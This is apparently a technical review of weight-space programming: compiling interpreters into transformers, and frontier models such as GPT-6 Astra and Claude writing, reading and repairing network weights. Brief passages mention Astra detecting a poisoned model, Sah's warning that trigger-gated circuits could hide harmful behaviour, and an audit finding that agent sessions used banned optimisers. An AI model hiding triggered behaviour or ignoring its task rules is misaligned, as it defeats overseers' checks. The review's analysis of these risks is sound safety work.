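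Turkcan reached a similar result with a quite different machine, Loom, which keeps its whole memory in a fixed-size table and overwrites it on each pass through 8 layers. Each step therefore takes the same amount of computation however long the program has been running. Loom handles all 22 of its instructions with a single subtraction circuit. For example, it adds c to b by subtracting −c from b. Of its 4.7 million weights, 99.9% are zero. It runs a Sudoku solver of 284 instructions and a playable game of Snake, though the main version is limited to 8-bit numbers, from −128 to 127.

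Together these systems strongly support the expressivity premise. Older theory had already established that suitable weights exist. Percepta and Turkcan have shown that programmers can find such weights with a compiler and run substantial programs on them. The rebuild also supports the cost premise, because an AI agent completed it in under two days with very little expert help.

### Why not just call an interpreter?

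Language models already run programs by calling tools. The model writes code, an interpreter outside the model executes it, and the result goes back into the model's context. It therefore isn't obvious why anyone should put the interpreter inside the weights. Even *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* accepts that a language model with tools could "trivially" answer the questions its own system computes. The paper also reports that Claude Opus 4.7, when given the source code and asked to predict the steps of a run, wrote its own version of the interpreter in Python.

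There are three main replies, based on speed, transparency and differentiability.

The reply about speed is weak for all but the shortest programs. A tool call adds a fixed delay, because the system has to pause the model, start the interpreter and return the answer. Suppose this takes 50 milliseconds. In that time Percepta's model could write 1,500 tokens, enough for at least 300 instructions, so it would finish a very short program first. But a modern processor executes billions of simple instructions a second, while the transformer, at 30,000 tokens a second, executes at most 30,000. That makes the transformer slower by a factor of roughly 100,000 or more. An ordinary interpreter loses some of the processor's advantage, but far from all of it. A developer could also keep a WebAssembly interpreter running in the same program as the language model, which would remove most of the delay.

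In the other projects too, the way to make a compiled computer fast seems to be to stop running it as a transformer. Turkcan includes an ordinary interpreter that runs Loom's instructions without the transformer and gives identical results on every test. Turkcan offers it as the fast option for interactive use, since the transformer takes about 10 milliseconds per instruction on a good graphics card. The software architect's rebuild has since grown to 55 instructions, and oaustegard, in *llm-as-computer*, reports 1.2 million steps in 17 milliseconds. That is about 14 billionths of a second per step, which is probably only possible because the code skips most of the matrix multiplication.

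Transparency is a better reason, but it isn't unique to compiled weights. Percepta points out that a tool returns only an answer, whereas its model writes out every intermediate step. In principle, a language model could use those steps to stop a calculation that is going wrong. But an ordinary interpreter can also log each step, and the developer can choose how much of the log to show the model. This choice matters because most of the five million tokens in a Sudoku trace would be useless to a person or a language model.

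The third reply is that gradients, which indicate how to change the weights during training, can pass through a computation inside the network but not through an outside tool. austegard.com describes this as the main reason to prefer compiled weights, since a developer could train the language model and the executor as one system.

But the lookup that makes Percepta's machine exact also gives no useful information of this kind. Suppose the model should have read address 4 but sent the query for address 3. If training nudges the query from (3, 1) to (3.2, 1), address 3 scores 10.2 and address 4 scores 9.6, so the head still reads address 3. The output stays the same until the query's first coordinate passes 3.5, when the head switches to address 4, so the gradient doesn't indicate that a larger change would help.

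Softmax, the standard form of attention, would fix this by mixing in values from other addresses in proportion to e raised to their scores. A small change in the query would then cause a small change in the output. But with the scores for address 3 in the table, only about 56% of the result would come from the right address. Multiplying all the scores by 10 raises that to 99.99%, but then the output again barely responds to small changes in the query. A developer therefore has to trade exactness against useful gradients. Selecting a single token at each step creates the same difficulty, even with soft lookups.

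There may be good ways around this, such as training with soft lookups and switching to exact ones afterwards. But developers already use reinforcement learning to teach models to use outside tools. They reward correct final answers, which requires no gradient through the tool. Differentiability would be valuable if it made training much more efficient, but Percepta's demonstrations don't test whether it does.

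Percepta also makes the more philosophical argument that a system that can't compute "cannot truly internalize what computation is". It compares tool use to building an aeroplane, which doesn't give humans themselves the ability to fly. Having the machinery inside might give a model some deeper understanding, but installing an interpreter in its weights doesn't connect the interpreter to whatever the model has learned about arithmetic from text. If the language model only passes a program to the interpreter and reads the result, the interpreter is still a tool, even though both are in the same file.

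For most purposes, calling an ordinary interpreter is better today. Compiled weights might still be worth using where a system can't call outside software, or where exact rules have to run inside a trained network. Turkcan suggests building traffic rules into the network that a vehicle or a city uses to interpret camera images. The rules would run correctly every time, but a rule about stopping for pedestrians wouldn't help if the trained layers failed to detect the pedestrian.

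### The program and the decision to run it

Once a model contains an interpreter, adding a new skill takes about as much work as writing ordinary software. But coverage is as hard as before, because someone still has to write the program for each skill, as someone did for Sudoku, which has exact rules.

If access to every program were enough to replace pretraining, ordinary computers, which have had good software libraries for decades, could already do what a language model does. Percepta's hope that AI systems will grow by accumulating modules, as software does, therefore depends mostly on what the trained part of the system can add.

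Among other things, it must add the decision to run a program at all. Percepta's Sudoku demonstration doesn't test this, because a person had already chosen the solver and put the puzzle into the right form.

Joining compiled and trained parts is also a technical problem. *Compiling to transformers* (2026) points out that earlier compilers require the programmer to specify everything the transformer does, so they can't leave gaps for a trained network to fill. The paper proposes a compiler that accepts programs with undefined parts. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists two projects by other developers that compiled a processor into Qwen3.5-4B, a pretrained language model with about 4 billion weights.

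## A frontier model writes and repairs small networks

Percepta and Turkcan each had to build a compiler to put a program into weights. On 2 November 2026 Takehi and colleagues, four researchers at MIT, reported that a general-purpose language model could translate programs into weights itself. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra eight tasks that involved writing, reading or repairing the weights of other networks, and did not let it run gradient descent or any other training loop.

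They also published complete logs, so others could quickly rerun and extend the main experiments. An early complaint was that the experiments had less in common than the post suggested. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, points out that the post's summary moves straight from work Astra did in a single reply, without tools, to the repair of a language model, for which Astra could write Python and run the model. The table shows what each task allowed. A forward pass is one run of the network on a batch of inputs, and a batch could contain hundreds of problems.

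| Task | Weights in the network | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write networks that play three small video games | 20,000 | The game's rules and source code | Beat a trained network in one game of three |
| Write a network that plays Go on a 9×9 board | 1.5 million | Python, 0 to 50 forward passes | Beat small trained networks |
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | The weights as text | 4 of 4 right |
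| Name the shape an image generator draws | 24,000 | The weights as text | 3 of 3 right |
| Name the language of a small text model | 7.2 million | Python | 6 of 6 attempts right |
| Pick the more sycophantic of two language models | 270 million | Python | Failed all 4 attempts |
| The same, with a view of the models' attention patterns | 270 million | Python, up to 16 texts | 3 of 3 right |
| Repair a network that drives a simulated car | 172,000 | The weights as text, a recording of one failure | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
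| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at maths | 800 million | Python, 50 forward passes | 7.9% to 48.1% |
| Improve Gemma 3 270M at maths | 270 million | Python, 50 forward passes | 6.8% to 7.7% at most |

Maier counts the written networks and the repairs as strong evidence because the MIT group scored them over hundreds or thousands of trials. The reading results are weaker, since most consist of three or four correct answers to problems the researchers designed.

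### Writing networks that play games

The video games were Breakout, Asterix and Seaquest, from a miniature version of a standard collection of Atari games. In a single reply, Astra had to give all 20,486 weights of a network that would play the game, without testing anything first. For comparison, the MIT group trained networks of the same design for 500 million steps with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The group then scored Astra's networks over 1,000 games each. At the Alan Turing Institute, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated the test in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026).

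| Game | Astra's network | PPO network | Astra's networks in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517 | 25 | 514, 550 and 307 |
| Asterix | 53 | 55 | 66 on average |
| Seaquest | 53 | 89 | 26 |

The margin at Breakout is so large partly because the baseline was weak. Goworek and colleagues mention a carefully tuned PPO network that scored 679, although its developers may have counted points differently.

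In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. Astra first designed a strategy of predicting where the ball would land and moving the paddle there, then encoded it in the network. Two units in the first layer track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will come down after bouncing off the side walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. Nothing in the network responds to the bricks. Only 815 of the weights are nonzero, and some are as large as 1,000, which makes the units behave like on/off switches. A PPO network, which is trained by gradient descent, instead uses nearly all of its weights, and they are typically below 0.1.

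Goworek and colleagues confirmed that the network is a translated program by translating it back. They gave its weights to Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which could analyse them but not run the network. Each model wrote a Python program, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. The Turing group also ruled out that Astra had memorised a Breakout network. It asked Astra for networks to play mirrored and upside-down versions of Breakout that exist nowhere else. These networks averaged 515, while the network for the ordinary game scored almost nothing on either version.

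If the network is a program, the natural baseline is the same strategy written as ordinary code. Maier noticed that the MIT post lacked this baseline, and Goworek and colleagues added it by using the same prompt to ask for Python instead of weights. Every model's programs beat its networks. Astra's networks kept between half and two-thirds of its programs' scores. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, wrote a Breakout program that scored 580 but a network that scored only about 31. Models could therefore write good programs for these games before they could put those programs into weights, and the recent advance is in that translation. This supports the cost premise, because the translation was the part people found painful.

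For Go, Astra wrote a network of 1.5 million weights in Python. The network encoded ideas that human players use, such as a group's liberties (the empty points next to it), groups that are one move from capture, and eyes, the enclosed points that keep a group alive. When Astra had no forward passes to use while writing it, the network won 54 to 55% of 2,000 games against each of two small PPO networks. When Astra had 50 passes to try out versions and study losses, the win rate rose to 81 to 84%. Against a PPO network of the same size trained on 20.5 million games, Astra's network won 26 to 43% without passes and 70 to 79% with 50. Testing appears to have helped a lot, though the comparison rests on a single network per budget. The MIT group didn't play Astra's network against an established Go program, so its strength by ordinary standards is unknown.

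### Handwritten digits and science questions

These games suit a programmer because a few exact rules are enough to play them well. Recognising handwritten digits is a better test of the coverage premise because people do it easily, but nobody can state the rules they use.

Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a digit classifier under the same conditions as the video games, with one reply, no tools and no images. Its three networks averaged 49.6% accuracy, against about 10% for guessing. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit scores 82.0%, and ordinary training of the same network reaches 96.7%. Astra can evidently turn a vague knowledge of what digits look like into weights that do much better than guessing, but they are still much worse than the average-image comparison, which is about the simplest classifier anyone could fit to the data.

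Toumbourou (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 more help. Claude had 50 attempts to write code that set the 5,994 weights of a small image network. After each one it saw the network's loss and accuracy on 10,000 training images, and a table of which digits the network confused. The rules forbade fitting, regression and automatic search. The best of three runs went as follows:

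- Claude began with line detectors at four angles and hand-drawn templates of the digits, which scored 71%.
- It added detectors for holes and corners, and reached 83% by step 18.
- It spent steps 19 to 30 measuring strokes in the training images, and at step 31 rebuilt the classifier from those measurements. Accuracy rose to 89%.
- Further calibration brought it to 91.3%. The other two runs finished at 88.3% and 91.2%.

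Researchers built digit recognisers in much this way before deep learning. In 1998 LeCun and colleagues complained that the accuracy of such systems depended on the designer's choice of features, which had to be redone for every new problem. An agent can redo this work far more easily than a person, which weakens the complaint. But the coverage premise rules out fitting to data, and only the first attempt, which reached 71%, clearly avoided it. A classifier built from measured strokes is close to a fitted one, even though Claude, not an optimiser, set the weights.

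Factual knowledge raises the same problem. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, asked three frontier models to write a system that answers school science questions with four options each. The models saw only ten sample questions and could choose any design. None chose a transformer. All three wrote out facts as sentences and compiled them into a table, with one row per fact. To score an option, the system looks for the row that best matches both the question and the option:

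score = largest value, over all rows, of (match with question) × (match with option)

For "Which adaptation helps a bird fly?", the row for "Hollow bones make birds light so they can fly" matches both the question and the option "hollow bones", so that option wins. A programmer can trace a wrong answer to a row and rewrite that row, as with Cyc's assertions. Deleting a row changes only about one other answer in the test.

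The best table scored 54.4% after five rounds of improvement and cost $144 in fees for the model that wrote it. Small networks that Ok and Lee trained from scratch on 3,358 questions reached at most 32.7%, little better than guessing. So when data is scarce and there is no pretraining, writing works much better than training. However, a pretrained Qwen3.5-0.8B fine-tuned on the same questions scored 82.1%, which is 27.7 points higher than the best table, a large gap on a test with a narrow subject and a fixed format. The written facts also came from pretrained models.

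### Reading trained weights

Repairing a trained network, or attaching a module to it, requires knowing something about what its weights compute. Astra's four correct guesses about games are weaker evidence of this skill than they seem, because the inputs to those networks had labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", with one input for each square of the grid. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, used three lines of Python to compute how strongly the first layer responds to each square. The resulting picture for Breakout shows the player in a line along the bottom, which makes the game easy to identify.

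Astra does get information from the weights. Goworek and colleagues found that Astra and Opus 5.5 were right 12 times out of 12, but did no better than chance after the researchers shuffled the weights. On three games that the Turing group invented, though, Astra recovered the layout of the board but mostly missed how the game worked, including which action did what.

Even a model on a laptop can do some of this. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) got correct answers for Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, each after about an hour of computation. With many more runs, Goworek and colleagues found that the same model was right only 50 times out of 132, compared with 17 out of 116 on shuffled weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes how the model it tested reads weights as "local arithmetic plus priors",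 which seems about right for the game networks too.

Language models are harder to read because their weights have no labels that refer to a board. Astra correctly identified the attention heads that copy earlier text in three small models, using a method that human researchers had published. It could not tell which of two models was sycophantic until it saw their attention patterns. In all 10 runs of the Turing group's tests, it picked out a small language model that someone had poisoned during training, but it never found the trigger phrase or said what the bad behaviour was. An engineer usually needs to know what a fault is to remove it, so this sort of reading is not yet much use for repair.

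### How Astra repaired a language model

The simpler of the two successful repairs was to a network that drives a simulated car. The car has to back up before it can clear a ramp, and the original network failed all 256 attempts. Given the weights and one recorded failure, Astra changed 3.5% of the weights in a single reply. The car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs.

The widely reported repair was to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model. In its "thinking" mode, where it writes out its reasoning before answering, the model tends to repeat the same few lines until it runs out of tokens. This happened on 93% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, even with a limit of 32,768 tokens.

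*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reconstructs the edit from the logs. The model represents each token as a vector of 1,024 numbers, and every layer adds another vector to it. Astra wrote four short pieces of productive reasoning and a looping version of each, and ran the model on all eight. It subtracted the average vector of the productive texts from the average vector of the looping texts, and scaled the difference to length 1. The result, u, is the direction in which the vectors shift when the model loops.

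Part of what each layer adds is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, the columns of one of its weight matrices. The dot product u · w measures how hard a column w pushes the model towards looping. Astra changed columns by the rule

w ← w − α (u · w) u

Setting α = 1 removes the column's component along u. Setting α = 6 reverses that component and makes it five times as large, so a column that added 2 along u now adds −10.

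Astra tested versions of this on practice problems. The original model got about 9% right. Applying the rule with α = 1 to every column in layers 15 and 19 raised this to 33%, while using a random direction in place of u gave 12.5%. The best version got 55%, using α = 6 on 64 columns in each of the two layers. These were the columns that wrote the most u during loops. Those columns contain 131,072 weights (2 layers × 64 columns × 1,024 weights), or 0.016% of the model.

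The MATH-500 score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the token limit fell from 93% to 33%. The score on an instruction-following test rose from 21.0% to 62.3%. TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground* suggests how such a blunt edit could leave ordinary reasoning mostly intact. In four recorded loops, the push from the edited columns was two to four times larger inside the loop than elsewhere in the same run.

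Goedecke recognises this as a standard technique. Engineers already find a direction linked to some unwanted behaviour, such as refusing requests, and remove it from the weights. He thinks a competent human researcher would have done what Astra did, and he is probably right. His argument is a strong reply to the MIT group's suggestion that Astra went well beyond what people can do. It matters less for the cost premise, because module writing needs an agent that does competent human work at a low price.

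The price of this repair was not especially low, however. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, reports that it took 158 turns and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours of waiting during an outage. According to Barry, Astra found u in 15 minutes and then spent about 8 hours choosing which columns to change and by how much. He replaced that search with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints. If h is the vector of activations that multiplies the columns at a given token, and v holds the amount of u to add to each column, the program solves

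minimise Σ|v| subject to v · h ≤ −δ at looping tokens, and |v · h| ≤ ε at productive ones

The program looks for the smallest edit that pushes looping tokens away from u by at least δ and moves productive tokens by at most ε. Since no edit satisfies every constraint, it adds a penalty for each violation. Each solution took about a minute. With Astra's direction and layers, Barry's edit changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's in the same test. With a direction found by a simple repetition detector, the score was 47.8%. Most of Astra's useful contribution therefore seems to have been finding where the fault was. Yao (2026), in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, computes many such edits with fixed formulas. On part of one public benchmark, these edits scored 81 points, compared with 76 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

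Gradient descent is also a strong competitor. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) trained between 140 and 139,750 of Qwen's weights on the model's own correct answers, which took two to nine minutes on one graphics chip. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the trained edit scored 39.5% and Astra's scored 6.7%. At the full limit, Astra's scored 52.1% and the trained edit about 46%. This casts some doubt on the MIT group's forecast that language models will replace today's optimisers, since ordinary training got most of the gain in a tiny fraction of the time.

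### Removing an obstacle or adding an ability

An edit can raise a model's score by adding an ability the model lacks or by removing something that hides an ability it already has. Qwen's higher score therefore does not prove the claim in many headlines that Astra made it six times better at maths. A simple way to tell which happened is to run the unedited model in a way that avoids whatever might be hiding the ability.

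For Qwen that means turning off thinking mode, which is off by default. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes an independent test in which the unedited model scored 44 to 52% on MATH-500 with thinking off, about the same as the edited model with thinking on. In another replication, the edit slightly lowered the score when thinking was off. The MIT group replied that turning thinking off doesn't fix the weights. This is true, and the repair is useful to developers who need thinking mode. But the model already had the mathematical ability. The MIT post itself says that ending the loops "lets the model finish answers it could already work out".

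Astra's less successful attempts fit this explanation, since the score jumped only in the attempt that broke the loops. With 10 and 25 forward passes, about 87% of answers still hit the token limit, and the scores were 12.3% and 14.1%.

Syed's work shows that Qwen had even more hidden ability than these numbers reflect. Combining a half-strength version of the trained edit with Astra's edit raised the score to 62.2%, well above the original model's score with thinking off. The training used only answers that Qwen had produced itself, so this gain also seems to come more from uncovering an ability than from adding one.

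Google's Gemma 3 270M served as the control. It rarely loops, so there was no similar obstacle to remove. With the same tools and budget, Astra raised its MATH-500 score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%, a gain Astra described as "not established". *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of work, likewise found that language models can write small control policies from scratch but can't yet reliably patch large models without damaging them.

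The Qwen repair therefore does not support the reduction claim. It made what Qwen had learned in pretraining easier to use, but Qwen had still needed all of that pretraining to learn the mathematics. Gemma lacked the mathematics, so a repair would have had to add it. AI agents have added narrower missing skills to a model, but they did so by adding a complete algorithm for each one.

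## Skill modules written by an AI agent

Takehi and colleagues concluded in *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) that editing weights can't add an ability the model lacks. Later in November 2026, Rivadeneira Quintero reported a clear counterexample. An AI agent wrote skills into two small language models, including some the models had lacked even with help, such as tracking shuffled objects. Several of these skills then worked at the same time in one model. This result is the strongest evidence for the add-on claim and the main test so far of the composition premise.

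### Checking that a skill is missing

An experiment on adding skills must first show that the model doesn't already have them. AI agents are bad at judging this. *WeightBench* includes five tasks in which the agent must decide whether an edit is merely difficult or would need knowledge the model never had. Three Claude models scored between 0.49 and 0.50 out of 1, about the same as guessing, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.26.

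Rivadeneira Quintero therefore tested each host model before letting the agent change it. The host answered directly, then reasoned step by step, then reasoned with the correct algorithm in its prompt. A skill counted as absent if none of these methods beat guessing by more than five percentage points. One such skill was tracking shuffled objects, a puzzle in which a few people each hold one object and swap in pairs, and the model has to say who ends up with what. With three objects and the algorithm in its prompt, Qwen2.5-1.5B got 38.0% right, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

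The same model already had some of the other skills in part. On the puzzle about who is lying, it scored 53% when it answered directly but up to 84% when it reasoned first. A module for that puzzle makes the skill faster and more reliable, which is useful but less surprising.

### How the agent wrote the modules

The agent was Claude Opus 5.5, working through Anthropic's coding tool for up to 12 hours per session. It could read and analyse the host's weights without limit, but it could run the host only 50 times, on up to 512 prompts each time. Its practice problems had up to 12 digits for addition and 6 for multiplication. It could also request its module's accuracy on a validation set whose problems it couldn't see.

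The agent added new attention heads and neurons, behind gates, inside the host's existing layers. In 54 of 55 sessions it left every original weight alone. One addition module has 330 neurons and 90 attention heads, spread over six layers, and it adds roughly as people do on paper:

1. A head checks that the prompt has the expected form.
2. Other heads measure how long the numbers are and fetch the two digits, a and b, in the current column.
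3. Neurons look at the columns to the right and work out the carry, c. A column creates a carry if its digits sum to 10 or more, and passes one along if they sum to 9.
4. The module writes (a + b + c) mod 10 as the next digit of the answer.

The agent also had a manual, which makes some of the results less impressive. For multiplication, object tracking and the lies puzzle, the manual described algorithms and designs that had worked in earlier sessions. For following walking directions and evaluating true-or-false expressions, the manual specified only what the module had to compute, and the agent designed the circuit itself. Every module the agent finished for those two tasks scored 100% on new problems in the standard wording.

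The agent's instructions banned gradients and numerical optimisers, but an audit found that 21 of the 55 sessions had set a few constants by a small numerical search, and 13 had used some form of gradient ascent. None of the searches used the answers to practice problems, and sessions without them did about as well, so these violations don't much weaken the result.

Before the sessions began, Rivadeneira Quintero fixed the test problems, the rules for success and the sentences that would report each outcome, and stored digital fingerprints of the files in the Bitcoin blockchain. A program that nobody could change afterwards then ran the final test once. The plan had about thirty amendments, all but one written before anyone collected the results.

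### Numbers longer than the agent could try

All ten addition modules, five in each of two Qwen models, solved every test problem up to 30 digits. All ten multiplication modules, five in Qwen2.5-1.5B and five in Google's Gemma 3 1B, scored 100.0% on numbers of 13 to 20 digits. The agent had never run the host models on problems nearly that long.

For comparison, Rivadeneira Quintero trained a LoRA on 25,600 practice examples, as many prompts as the agent's 50 passes allowed. The table gives accuracy in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

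| Task | Digits | Written modules | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1–12 | 100% | 91.5% |
| Addition | 13–20 | 100% | 13.0% |
| Addition | 21–30 | 100% | 0.0% |
| Multiplication | 13–20 | 100% | 0.5% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to training, because the LoRA had only problems and answers to learn from, while the agent already knew how to multiply. Rivadeneira Quintero also didn't test training methods designed for longer inputs. But writing modules is supposed to take advantage of the agent's knowledge of the algorithm, which is a large advantage for arithmetic.

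The addition modules aren't fully exact. They check for carries only within a limited window, so a run of columns that each sum to 9 can make them give a wrong answer. The run needs to be five to eight columns long, depending on the module. Two random digits sum to 9 one time in ten, so any particular five columns all do so once in 100,000 times, and a test of 3,000 random problems will usually contain no such run. But it is easy to write a problem that does, such as 5,555,555,555 + 4,444,444,445, where the carry from the last column has to travel through nine columns that each sum to 9. Ordinary addition code handles this correctly. Like other software, a written module needs tests designed for awkward cases, because random problems are unlikely to include them.

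The modules are also sensitive to hardware. On a laptop's graphics chip, three of the five multiplication modules in Qwen failed a 20-digit problem they had solved on the chip used for the tests, giving the same wrong answer as the unmodified model.

### Where the 21 points came from

Rivadeneira Quintero put five modules into one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B. One handles the three object-tracking subtasks in BIG-Bench Hard, which use three, five and seven objects. Three others handle the lies puzzle, the walking directions and the true-or-false expressions. The fifth does multiplication, which the benchmark doesn't test. The model's BIG-Bench Hard score rose from 19.95 to 41.05, while the best of three measurements of the 7-billion-weight version was 35.01.

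The scoring method makes it possible to work out how large the gain could have been. Each subtask's accuracy is first rescaled so that guessing earns 0 and perfection earns 100:

score = 100 × (accuracy − guessing) / (100 − guessing)

Anything below guessing counts as 0, and the benchmark score is the average over 24 subtasks. The original model left this much room for improvement:

| Subtask | Guessing | Accuracy of original model | Rescaled score | Largest possible gain |
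|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking 3 objects | 33.3% | 31.6% | 0 | 100 |
| Tracking 5 objects | 20.0% | 17.6% | 0 | 100 |
| Tracking 7 objects | 14.3% | 13.6% | 0 | 100 |
| Who is lying | 50.0% | 52.8% | 5.6 | 94.4 |
| Walking directions | 50.0% | 57.2% | 14.4 | 85.6 |
| True-or-false expressions | 50.0% | 83.6% | 67.2 | 32.8 |

The last column totals 512.8, which divided by 24 is 21.37. Perfect scores on all six subtasks could therefore have added at most 21.37 points to the average, and the modules added 21.10. The shortfall probably comes mostly from the number format. The modules require the host to run at higher numerical precision, and that change alone lowered the unmodified model's score by 0.20.

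The gain therefore almost exactly matches the value of the skills the agent wrote, with no effect on other abilities. The model with modules got the same questions right as the unmodified model at the same precision across all 4,261 questions in the other 18 subtasks. It also gave identical answers to 15,845 questions from five other tests. Its score of 41.05 is an average of 100 on six subtasks and about 21 on the rest, which include recognising sarcasm and recommending films. Gemma's result was similar, with a possible gain of about 22.5 points and an actual gain of 22.6.

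Rivadeneira Quintero tested whether exact arithmetic would help with harder mathematics, using word problems that involve large numbers. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 23.5% of them by reasoning step by step. A perfect external calculator for addition and subtraction raised this to 28.25%, and one for all four operations raised it to 32.0%. Even an ideal arithmetic module would leave about two-thirds of the problems unsolved, because the model would still have to work out what to calculate.

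### When the wording changes

An early object-tracking module relied on fixed wording. It got a perfect score on practice variants that changed names, objects and individual words. When the sentence structure changed, it scored 31%, 30% and 25% with three, five and seven objects, while the unmodified model scored 37%, 19% and 15%. The module's algorithm was still correct, but it could not parse the new sentences.

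Rivadeneira Quintero then reclassified that round as development work and added a warning to the manual that sentence structure would change. The next modules did much better. Of the 35 given the reworded test, 29 still scored 100% on every subtask, and the lowest result was 76.8%. Rewording hurt the LoRA more. On the lies puzzle, its accuracy in Qwen fell from 99.9% to 55.8%, while the modules stayed at 100%.

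The agents knew what kinds of rewording to expect, though, and no one has tested the modules on freely worded problems. Even so, the Gemma model with several modules scored only 78.3% on reworded walking directions. It got every problem right when the walker always faced forward, but only 57.7% when the walker turned, where guessing would score 50%. A user who tried a few forward-facing examples would reasonably conclude that the module worked.

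Keeping a module inactive on ordinary text is comparatively easy, because its gate can require a very specific trigger. But a more specific trigger misses more rewordings of the same question. This is tolerable for a company that controls every prompt, but a serious problem for a general assistant, whose users won't know the template.

### Arithmetic circuits from formulas

In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) compiled arithmetic into two larger pretrained models without an agent. A compiler computes the new weights from formulas, using details of the model's design and its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The resulting circuits add, subtract and multiply numbers of up to six digits, with some limits on the size of products. On 1,200 problems, installing the circuits raised the share of answers whose first whole number was right from 15.7% to 97.1% for IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and from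 47.3% to 99.5% for Qwen3.5-4B.

The main difficulty is normalisation. Before most layers use the numbers that represent a token, the model divides each one by their root mean square, which is roughly their typical size. This helps keep training stable, but a circuit then receives the same digit at a different size each time. A stored 7 arrives as 3.5 if the typical size is 2, and as 0.7 if it is 10. The multiplier applied to the digit, λ, can vary more than 250-fold, according to Sah.

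The two-neuron adder described earlier would fail under these conditions. Its carry neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1), which becomes ReLU(λa + λb − 1). If λ is 0.4, then 1 + 1 gives ReLU(−0.2), which is 0, and the carry disappears. If λ is 3, then 1 + 0 gives 2, and the circuit carries when it shouldn't.

Sah deals with this by storing a reference number, r = 1, next to each value x. Normalisation multiplies both by λ, so their ratio still equals x. Neural network layers can't divide directly, but a group of neurons can approximate division well:

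x / r ≈ (12Δ/π²) · Σₖ SiLU(−e^(kΔ) · λr) · (−e^(kΔ) · λx)

These models already use SiLU, a smooth variant of ReLU. Each neuron k in the sum magnifies the inputs by a different amount, and the magnifications are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. If λ doubles, neurons with less magnification contribute what neurons with more magnification did before, so the total hardly changes. A spacing of Δ = 0.55 causes an error below 0.001%. When Sah used a single magnification instead, accuracy in a related test fell from 96.7% to 8.3% in Granite and from 99.7% to 20.0% in Qwen.

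The circuit also needs a place to store its intermediate results. Both models represent each token as 2,560 numbers, and after training they use every direction in that space to some extent. Sah tried to make room in Granite by removing the least-used directions. The arithmetic worked, but perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 14 to 1,743, which means the model could barely write any more.

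Making the model wider avoids this. Sah added 1,140 new numbers per token to Granite and set all the weights between the new numbers and the old ones to zero, so the language part can't read the circuit's numbers and the circuit can't overwrite the language part's. Only normalisation still links the two parts, because it averages over all the numbers. Most of the new numbers are close to zero, so going from 2,560 numbers to 3,700 lowers the average and makes the old numbers come out about 20% too large. Multiplying them by √(2560/3700), or 0.83, corrects this. With the correction, Granite's perplexity stayed at 14.30. Without it, perplexity on another set of texts rose from 42 to 82.

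Widening nearly doubles the number of weights in Granite, but only 1.33 million of the new weights are nonzero. With software that skips the zeros, the widened model needs about 16% more memory than the original.

These circuits are easier to trigger in useful ways than Rivadeneira Quintero's modules. They switch on mid-text when the model writes a suitable calculation, and the model then continues its sentence. They stayed off in all 11,134 cases where they should have, including dates, web addresses and computer code, but they also fail to switch on for some real calculations, such as 888+-25= written without spaces.

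Granite's early results show that a circuit's correct answer can still lower the host model's score if the model can't use it. Granite's tokenizer groups digits in chunks of up to three, but the first version of the circuit wrote one digit at a time. On 60 school word problems, the model's score fell from 68% to 37%. In 18 of the 19 problems that the model newly got wrong, the circuit calculated correctly but the model misread the number. Writing answers in the usual chunks fixed this. On the full set of 1,319 problems, the final circuits raised both models' scores by about one point, so exact arithmetic again did little to improve mathematical reasoning.

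A circuit that adds exactly nothing until its trigger appears would also be a good place to hide harmful behaviour, and Sah warns that ordinary benchmarks can't reliably detect it. People who download a model would have to check its weights for suspicious structure, or confirm that the file is the one its developer released.

### Edits that use what the host already knows

A module can be much smaller if the host has already learned most of what the skill requires. In *WeightCode*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write programs that inspect a trained network and calculate changes to its weights. One network had learned to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. Its training data included "jump" only on its own, and it failed every longer command that contained the word. Claude's program set the network's representation of "jump" to the average of those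 for "walk", "look" and "run", and added an output for the new action. Changing only 257 weights was enough to raise accuracy on the longer commands from 0% to 99.8%, because the network had already learned what "twice" does to a verb. Training on commands generated from the grammar achieved about the same accuracy but changed 152,718 weights.

The vision modules are similar. Claude studied a small image classifier and found that noise shifts the classifier's internal numbers in a consistent direction. Claude then rewrote a few little-used neurons as gates that detect the shift and subtract it. The main gate opened on 99.5% of noisy image patches and 0.5% of clean ones. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, two programs for noise used 128 labelled images and improved a different classifier by 10.5 and 17.6 points, after subtracting any loss on clean images. The best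 of eight fine-tuning methods gained 8.7 points from the same 128 images.

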